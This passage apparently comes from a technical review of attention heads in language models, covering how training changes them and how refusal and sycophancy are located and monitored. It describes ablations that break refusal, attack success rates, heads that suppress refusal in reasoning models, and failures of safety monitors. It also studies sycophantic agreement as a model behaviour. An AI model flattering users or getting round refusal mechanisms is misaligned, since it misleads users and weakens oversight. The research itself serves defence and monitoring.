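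Training can also strengthen retrieval heads. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) trained models to avoid the answers they gave when those heads were masked. The average retrieval score rose from 0.017 to 0.020 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 0.020 to 0.021 in Qwen3-8B.

Induction scores change less consistently. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) found lower scores after instruction tuning in Llama and Mistral, but almost no change in Qwen.

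The effect of instruction tuning on function-vector heads depends on how the prompt presents the task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts that give examples with prompts that give instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two kinds of prompt shared only four of their top 20 heads, both before and after tuning. After tuning, the heads used only for instructions were in earlier layers on average. Davidson and colleagues conclude that tuning leaves the heads used for examples largely unchanged, but their evidence is indirect, because the four shared heads may not be the same ones before and after tuning.

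During OLMo 2 7B's further training, function vectors from instructions became more effective after training on example responses, and again after training on preferences between responses. The final reinforcement learning stage made little difference. In three base models, adding the instruction vector from the tuned version greatly improved accuracy. This suggests that the base models could already use such a vector, and that tuning mainly taught them to produce it from instructions.

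*Thinking Sparks!* used Tigges and colleagues' circuit-finding method to study training for mathematical reasoning. About two-thirds of the heads in the base model's circuits remained active after distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions added many heads, most of which stayed. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that favors answers scoring above their group's average, added fewer heads to the circuit in a Qwen model, and their number rose and fell with the reward. It added many more in a Llama model than in the Qwen one.

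It isn't clear how much of this reflects real changes in the heads. The method keeps only the highest-ranked edges, so a small change in a score can add or remove a head. The prompts also differed between the base and reasoning models, because each prompt had to match how the model normally begins an answer.

The ablations are inconclusive. Removing the new heads from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem math competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing them raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

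### The largest models tested

Most of these findings come from models far smaller than today's leading ones, and the evidence that reinforcement learning switches heads on and off comes from some of the smallest.

| Claim | Largest model tested |
|---|---|
| Models learn simple tasks after similar numbers of tokens | Pythia 12B |
| Head types appear at similar times, the Mary-and-John algorithm stays stable, and circuits grow with size | Pythia 2.8B |
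| The heads that perform induction change during training | Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE |
| Size does not affect when induction heads form | Pythia 6.9B |
| Previous-token heads form earlier in larger models | Pythia 410M |
| Few-shot learning depends more on function-vector heads than on induction heads | Llama 2 7B |
| Some induction heads become function-vector heads | Pythia 6.9B |
| Models have a small set of retrieval heads | Yi-34B and Mixtral 8x7B |
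| Retrieval heads survive chat training | Qwen1.5-14B |
| The active retrieval heads vary from token to token | Llama 2 13B |
| Instruction tuning shifts the heads used for instructions | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Reinforcement learning switches heads on and off | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |

Davidson and colleagues note that earlier researchers extracted function vectors from Llama 2 70B. The mechanism therefore exists in at least one much larger model, but this does not show whether the same heads implement it before and after further training.

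## What this means for locating refusal and other safety-relevant mechanisms

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. If they knew which components produce a refusal, they could monitor those components and check them after each round of training. Several studies report heads with this role. But heads can have duplicates, other components can compensate for a missing head, and new heads can take over during training. One ablation is therefore not enough to show that particular heads produce refusals.

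### What the claim has to establish

The claim has four parts, and evidence for one part is not evidence for the others.

| Part of the claim | How to test it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The heads are sufficient | Run a harmless prompt, give only these heads their outputs from a harmful one, and see whether the model refuses | The test prompts happen to favor these heads |
| Nothing else is sufficient | Test other heads, combinations of heads, and MLPs | The search misses a duplicate or a backup |
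| This holds on new prompts | Use other topics and wordings | The heads respond to the style of the original prompts |
| This survives further training | Repeat the tests on the new model | Other heads have taken over |

Removing heads to see if the model stops refusing tests whether the model needs them, not whether they are sufficient for refusal. A head with a duplicate, for example, can be sufficient even though the model doesn't need it. An ablation can also stop refusals by making the output incoherent, so researchers need to check that the model still writes sensible answers.

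### Does refusal depend on a few heads?

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, found that refusal in the chat models Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b depends heavily on very few heads. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, reached a similar conclusion for four chat models, although by "few" they could mean dozens of heads.

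Other studies found that refusal is spread more widely. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found no compact set of heads that controls refusal in a small Qwen model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes refusal in OLMo-3 as written jointly by many heads.

The location of refusal heads may differ between model families. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) looked for heads that write along a direction shared by safety-based refusals and refusals based on missing knowledge. In Llama and Qwen models, the strongest of these heads were in the last fifth of the layers. In a Gemma model, they were spread from about 12% to 60% of the way through the layers. Ablating the top five heads weakened the signal along this direction more than ablating random heads did, but according to the paper, this doesn't establish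 a complete causal circuit.

Differences between models can't fully explain why studies find the important heads in different places, because Zhou's and Huang's teams both studied Llama-2-7b-chat. Zhou and colleagues found the heads mainly in early layers, while Huang and colleagues found them in middle and later layers. The two teams probably found different steps of the same process. Zhou's team looked for heads whose removal changes how the model represents harmful requests. Huang's team looked for heads that write directly along the refusal direction, which is the difference between the average residual stream vector on harmful requests and on harmless ones. An early head could detect harmful content and pass that information to later heads, much as duplicate-token heads in the Mary-and-John circuit pass a signal to the name movers.

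The choice of ablation method also affects which heads appear important. When Zhou and colleagues disabled heads in two ways, the resulting lists of the ten most important heads in Llama-2-7b-chat barely overlapped. The researchers suggest that redundancy may make some important heads look unimportant. Self-repair could have the same effect.

### What the MLPs contribute

Attention heads are only part of the refusal mechanism. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which edits the weights most responsible for refusal, found that its attribution scores were concentrated in the outputs of MLP layers. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) suggests that heads could still matter a great deal. It found that MLP layers push towards refusal about equally on harmful and harmless prompts, while several heads do so only on harmful ones.

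Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal exceeds 5. The MLPs always add 4, and the attention heads add 3 on harmful prompts and nothing on harmless ones. The totals are 7 and 4, so the model refuses only the harmful prompts. The MLPs contribute more, but the heads account for the whole difference between the two cases. Removing either would stop the refusals, so ablation alone would not show which one distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

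This may not resolve the whole disagreement. *C-ΔΘ* uses the same kind of attribution method as Tigges and colleagues. That method also compares pairs of prompts, so it should give less credit to a component that behaves the same on both. Regardless, a search limited to heads can't rule out that other components carry refusal.

### Training that spreads refusal over more heads

Huang and colleagues regard dependence on a small group of heads as a weakness, because an attack needs to get around only that group. Their remedy is to apply dropout to whole heads during safety training, switching them off at random. The output of an attention layer becomes

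$$\sum_h\frac{m_h}{1-\beta}\,O_h,$$

where $O_h$ is the normal output of head $h$, and $m_h$ is 0 with probability $\beta$ and 1 otherwise. They set $\beta=0.5$, which silences half of the heads on average and doubles the outputs of the rest.

Randomly turning off heads during training favors spreading refusal across more heads, as an invented example shows. Suppose each head is off half the time, and the outputs of active heads are doubled to compensate. Suppose also that refusal requires a signal of at least 1, and the heads supply 2 in total before doubling. If one head supplies all of it, the model fails to refuse half the time. If eight heads supply 0.25 each, any two active heads are enough, because each adds 0.5 after doubling. The model then fails to refuse only when fewer than two heads are active, which happens in 9 of 256 cases, or 3.5%.

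The safety data consisted of 256 harmful instructions paired with the model's own original responses. Huang and colleagues mixed in ordinary instructions, on which they left all heads active to preserve the model's other abilities. They then tested the models against four kinds of attack.

| Model | Harmful answers under attack, before | After | Refusals of harmless requests, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
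| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 38–100% | 0–0.7% | 79.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74–100% | 0–1.3% | 62.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 81–100% | 0–2% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 75–100% | 0.7–21% | 14.5% | 13.3% |

The refusal rates on harmless requests are high because the requests come from a test designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. These rates hardly changed, so the models did not become safer simply by refusing more of everything. General performance also changed little. For example, Llama-3's MMLU score fell from 65.0% to 63.8%, and its GSM8K score stayed at 75.7%.

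The results are encouraging, but the baseline is the original models, not models that received the same extra safety training with no heads switched off, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from spreading refusal over more heads. The tests also used only 50 harmful prompts, so a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

After the training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the researchers removed heads, which is the more direct evidence that the refusal signal had spread. But a stronger signal could have the same effect without spreading, because more of it would remain after the same heads were removed. Measuring each head's *share* of the signal before and after training would distinguish the two explanations.

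If the method works as intended, it makes refusal harder to locate, because removing one head at a time would have little effect. Failure to find refusal heads could therefore be a sign of robust safety training.

### Heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models

Some heads work against refusal. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found them in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to predict whether the model would refuse. For a residual stream vector $x$, the probe's refusal score is

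$$\sigma(w^\top x+b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ keeps the score between 0 and 1.

In poorly aligned models, the refusal score on harmful requests rose during the reasoning and then stayed high until the last few tokens before the answer, where it fell sharply. These tokens are a fixed template that marks the end of the reasoning, so they are the same for harmful and harmless requests. The drop must therefore depend on information that attention brings from earlier in the text.

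To find the heads responsible, Yin and colleagues passed each head's output through the probe separately. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the refusal score. Removing about 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%.

They don't recommend removing heads as a permanent fix, since the same heads may serve other tasks and self-repair limits what an ablation can achieve. Instead, they chose training examples by how far the refusal score dropped between the reasoning and the point just before the answer, for example from 0.9 to 0.2. They trained two models on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000. In the table, the first number in each pair is for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the second is for a 7-billion-parameter one.

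| Training examples | Harmful answers, direct requests | Harmful answers, disguised requests | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0%, 31.2% | 19.0%, 38.0% | 42.7%, 45.4% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5%, 1.0% | 2.0%, 1.0% | 40.7%, 42.9% |
| 5,600 chosen by a safety model | 4.0%, 1.5% | 6.5%, 1.8% | 40.8%, 43.7% |
| 700 with the largest drops | 5.0%, 3.0% | 6.0%, 6.0% | 41.7%, 44.7% |

The 700 examples gave most of the safety benefit and preserved slightly more of the models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A smaller training set may disturb a model less regardless of which examples it contains, so a comparison with 700 random examples would show how much the selection contributes.

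The probe may partly detect harmful content instead of an intention to refuse, because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its other examples came from ordinary conversations. A high score during the reasoning would then mean only that the model had recognized the harm. The ablation and training results don't depend on how the probe's score is interpreted, because they come from counting the model's actual answers.

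Reasoning models also have heads that support refusal. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identified some that attend strongly to the empty reasoning section when the model skips its reasoning. The most influential of these were in lower layers. A monitor that recorded only how active the "refusal heads" were could mislead, because more activity could mean either more refusal or less.

### Heads linked to sycophancy

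A similar disagreement exists about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found a sparse set of early heads that carry the user's opinion, and intervening on them substantially reduced sycophantic agreement. These heads were mostly different from those that retrieve the answer. A head's effect when the prompt added an opinion correlated only weakly (0.26) with its effect when the answer labels were swapped. In Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

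*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) selected heads using probes instead of ablations. It compared the 32 heads in a Gemma-3 model from which a probe best predicted sycophancy with the 32 that gave the worst predictions. The most predictive heads attended mainly to the later part of the conversation, where the user disagrees with the model's answer, while the least predictive attended more evenly. Accurate prediction shows only that a head contains the information, but steering the most predictive heads also reduced sycophancy, which is causal evidence.

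*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports a much more distributed mechanism for sycophancy. Ablating the ten strongest heads together produced only 1.6–4.4% of the effect of ablating the whole layer. This figure probably understates the heads' importance, because ablating a whole layer also disrupts many unrelated functions. A small change in the output can also reverse a close decision between agreeing and disagreeing. The study found its most sycophancy-specific head only through ablation, because the head's attention pattern had not stood out.

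### How many tests a claim needs

Researchers usually test a set of heads on a fixed batch of prompts and report the success rate. Suppose a set succeeds on 89.5% of all possible prompts, just below a required 90%. In a random batch of 100, it will succeed on more than 90 prompts about 39% of the time, so researchers will often wrongly conclude that the set meets the requirement.

He, Wu and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 small and five models of the same design, where they knew the correct answers. They tested claims that a set of heads no larger than a given size was sufficient. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, estimates from 100 prompts supported it 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts still supported it 16% of the time.

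Searching for heads adds another bias, because the best result among many candidates is likely to be partly due to luck. In a study of ten Pythia runs, the success rates measured during the search supported 151 of 855 false claims that one fewer head would be enough.

They propose testing new prompts one at a time and accepting a claim only when the evidence is strong enough to keep the chance of a false claim below a chosen level $\alpha$. For a set with true success rate $p$ and a required rate $\tau$, the average number of tests must be at least

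$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{p\log\frac{p}{\tau}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\tau}}.$$

The denominator measures how much an average test distinguishes a success rate of $p$ from one of $\tau$. With $\tau=90\%$ and $\alpha=5\%$, the formula gives these minimum averages:

| True success rate | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 42 |
| 95% | about 180 |
| 91% | about 5,200 |
| 90.5% | about 21,000 |

Near the required rate, halving the gap roughly quadruples the data needed to establish the claim. In simulations based on the Pythia runs, the researchers' procedure needed a median of 2.3 times the theoretical minimum.

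They then tested seven chat models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on the Mary-and-John task, recalling capitals, and answering multiple-choice questions. They certified 220 of 223 claims that a small set of heads was sufficient, using between 32 and 45,000 tests per claim. Finding one set that works is enough to prove such a claim, but proving that no smaller set works requires ruling out every smaller set. This took about 1,000 tests for all the single heads in a model and 100,000 to 300,000 for all the pairs. A model with 336 heads, for example, has 56,280 pairs.

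Even the more demanding claim does not establish that nothing else carries the behavior. Several different pairs of heads could be sufficient even when no single head is, and these tests did not cover MLPs. He et al. did not certify any claim about refusal heads, so the published claims about those heads have not met even the less demanding standard.

### Random controls and the choice of prompts

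To show that particular heads matter, researchers often compare removing them with removing random heads from the same layers, but a single random draw can be misleading. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) tested this on an induction task that Pythia 1B solved 4% of the time. Removing one random set of heads raised its accuracy to 36%, which on its own might have suggested that heads in these layers suppress induction. Eight further draws averaged 8%, ranging from 0.65% to 28%, and Xu could not find a consistent explanation for the large gains. In OLMo 1B, however, every draw stayed within about one percentage point of the intact model's accuracy.

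Xu recommends drawing random heads at least five times when removing them has a large or unexpected effect. This seems especially relevant to heads that suppress refusal, since the evidence for them is also an improvement after removal.

The heads that a search finds also depend on its prompts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five Pythia models on continuing a repeated sequence of random words. They ran separate circuit searches with common and rare words, repeated each search three times with new samples, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits contained different connections, as if the models used different mechanisms for common and rare words.

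But connections that appeared only in the circuit for one group of words also helped with the other groups. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches gave different circuits even when the words had the same frequency. The researchers conclude that a search finds one of many interchangeable circuits. When they trained small models to follow two different rules, their method correctly detected two mechanisms.

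The way researchers test a circuit can hide such differences. If they include a head because of one connection but leave its other connections active, the circuit also uses connections the search did not select. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Two collections of refusal prompts can therefore identify different heads even if the model handles both in the same way. Testing each set of heads on the other collection would show whether the difference matters. Varying word frequency in a copying task is a fairly mild change, however, and requests about weapons could well involve different mechanisms from requests about fraud.

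### Heads or directions as monitoring targets

A monitor can track individual heads, or it can measure the residual stream's projection onto a chosen direction. The projection sums the contributions of all the heads and MLPs up to that layer, so it depends less on which of them contribute. Suppose three heads each add 1 along the refusal direction, and after further training one of them adds 3 and the others add nothing. A monitor on one of the other two would drop from 1 to 0, while a monitor on the direction would read 3 both before and after.

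The evidence for directions is also stronger in some models. He et al. certified that a single direction largely controls refusal in five chat models, using 120 to 200 live tests per model. Adding such a direction made the models refuse 94.5–99.8% of harmless requests. Again, the claim is only that some direction is sufficient, so there may be others.

Not every model has a direction that accounts for refusal across varied requests. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found none in gpt-oss-20b. A probe can also fail on unfamiliar wording. In Kwon's tests, a probe for harmful content gave an average score of 0.97 to unsafe prompts worded like its training examples, but 0.49 to those worded differently.

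Where a monitor reads the refusal signal also matters. In the reasoning models that Yin and colleagues studied, a monitor that read the refusal score during the reasoning would have predicted refusals that never came. A monitor at the last tokens before the answer would have detected the drop in the score but not its cause. Head-level analysis complements monitoring a direction because tracing a change in the refusal signal back to the heads can suggest why it happened.

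### What to recheck after each training run

Safety training seems to build on components that already exist. Zhou and colleagues found that two chat models trained from the same base model shared many of their safety heads, and that a chat model stayed nearly as safe when all its attention weights were replaced with the base model's. This suggests that the heads learned to pick out the relevant information during pretraining, and that safety training mainly changed how the rest of the model used it.

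*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) supports this with small models trained to refuse one of two copying tasks. Refusal used the components that had been most important after pretraining, and these depended on the mix of pretraining tasks. With a balanced mix, refusal relied on the keys in the second attention layer. With an unbalanced mix, it also relied on that layer's values and on the MLP.

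Heads found in one chat model are a reasonable first guess for another model from the same base, but a poor guess after a new pretraining run, since even a new random seed can change which heads perform a given function. Further training of the same model can preserve or replace heads. In a 124-million-parameter model, Xu found the same five induction heads before and after additional training on different web text, but the new text was similar to the original and the training was short.

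After each training run, developers who rely on particular heads or directions should repeat at least these checks:

1. Measure refusals on harmful and harmless prompts that played no part in choosing the heads or the direction.
2. Test whether the old heads or direction are still sufficient, using new prompts.
3. Measure how often the monitor misses harmful requests or raises false alarms at its existing threshold, including on new wordings and at the token positions where it will run.
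4. Redraw the random heads for any comparison that uses them.

The second check is usually practical. In the audits by He and colleagues, the final tests of sufficiency took 340,000 live interventions, while finding and screening the candidates took 8 million on stored activations. If the old heads fail the check, the developers need to search again, because the model may still refuse through other heads. If they pass, training may still have added heads that suppress refusal on some requests, which a test of the old heads alone would not find.
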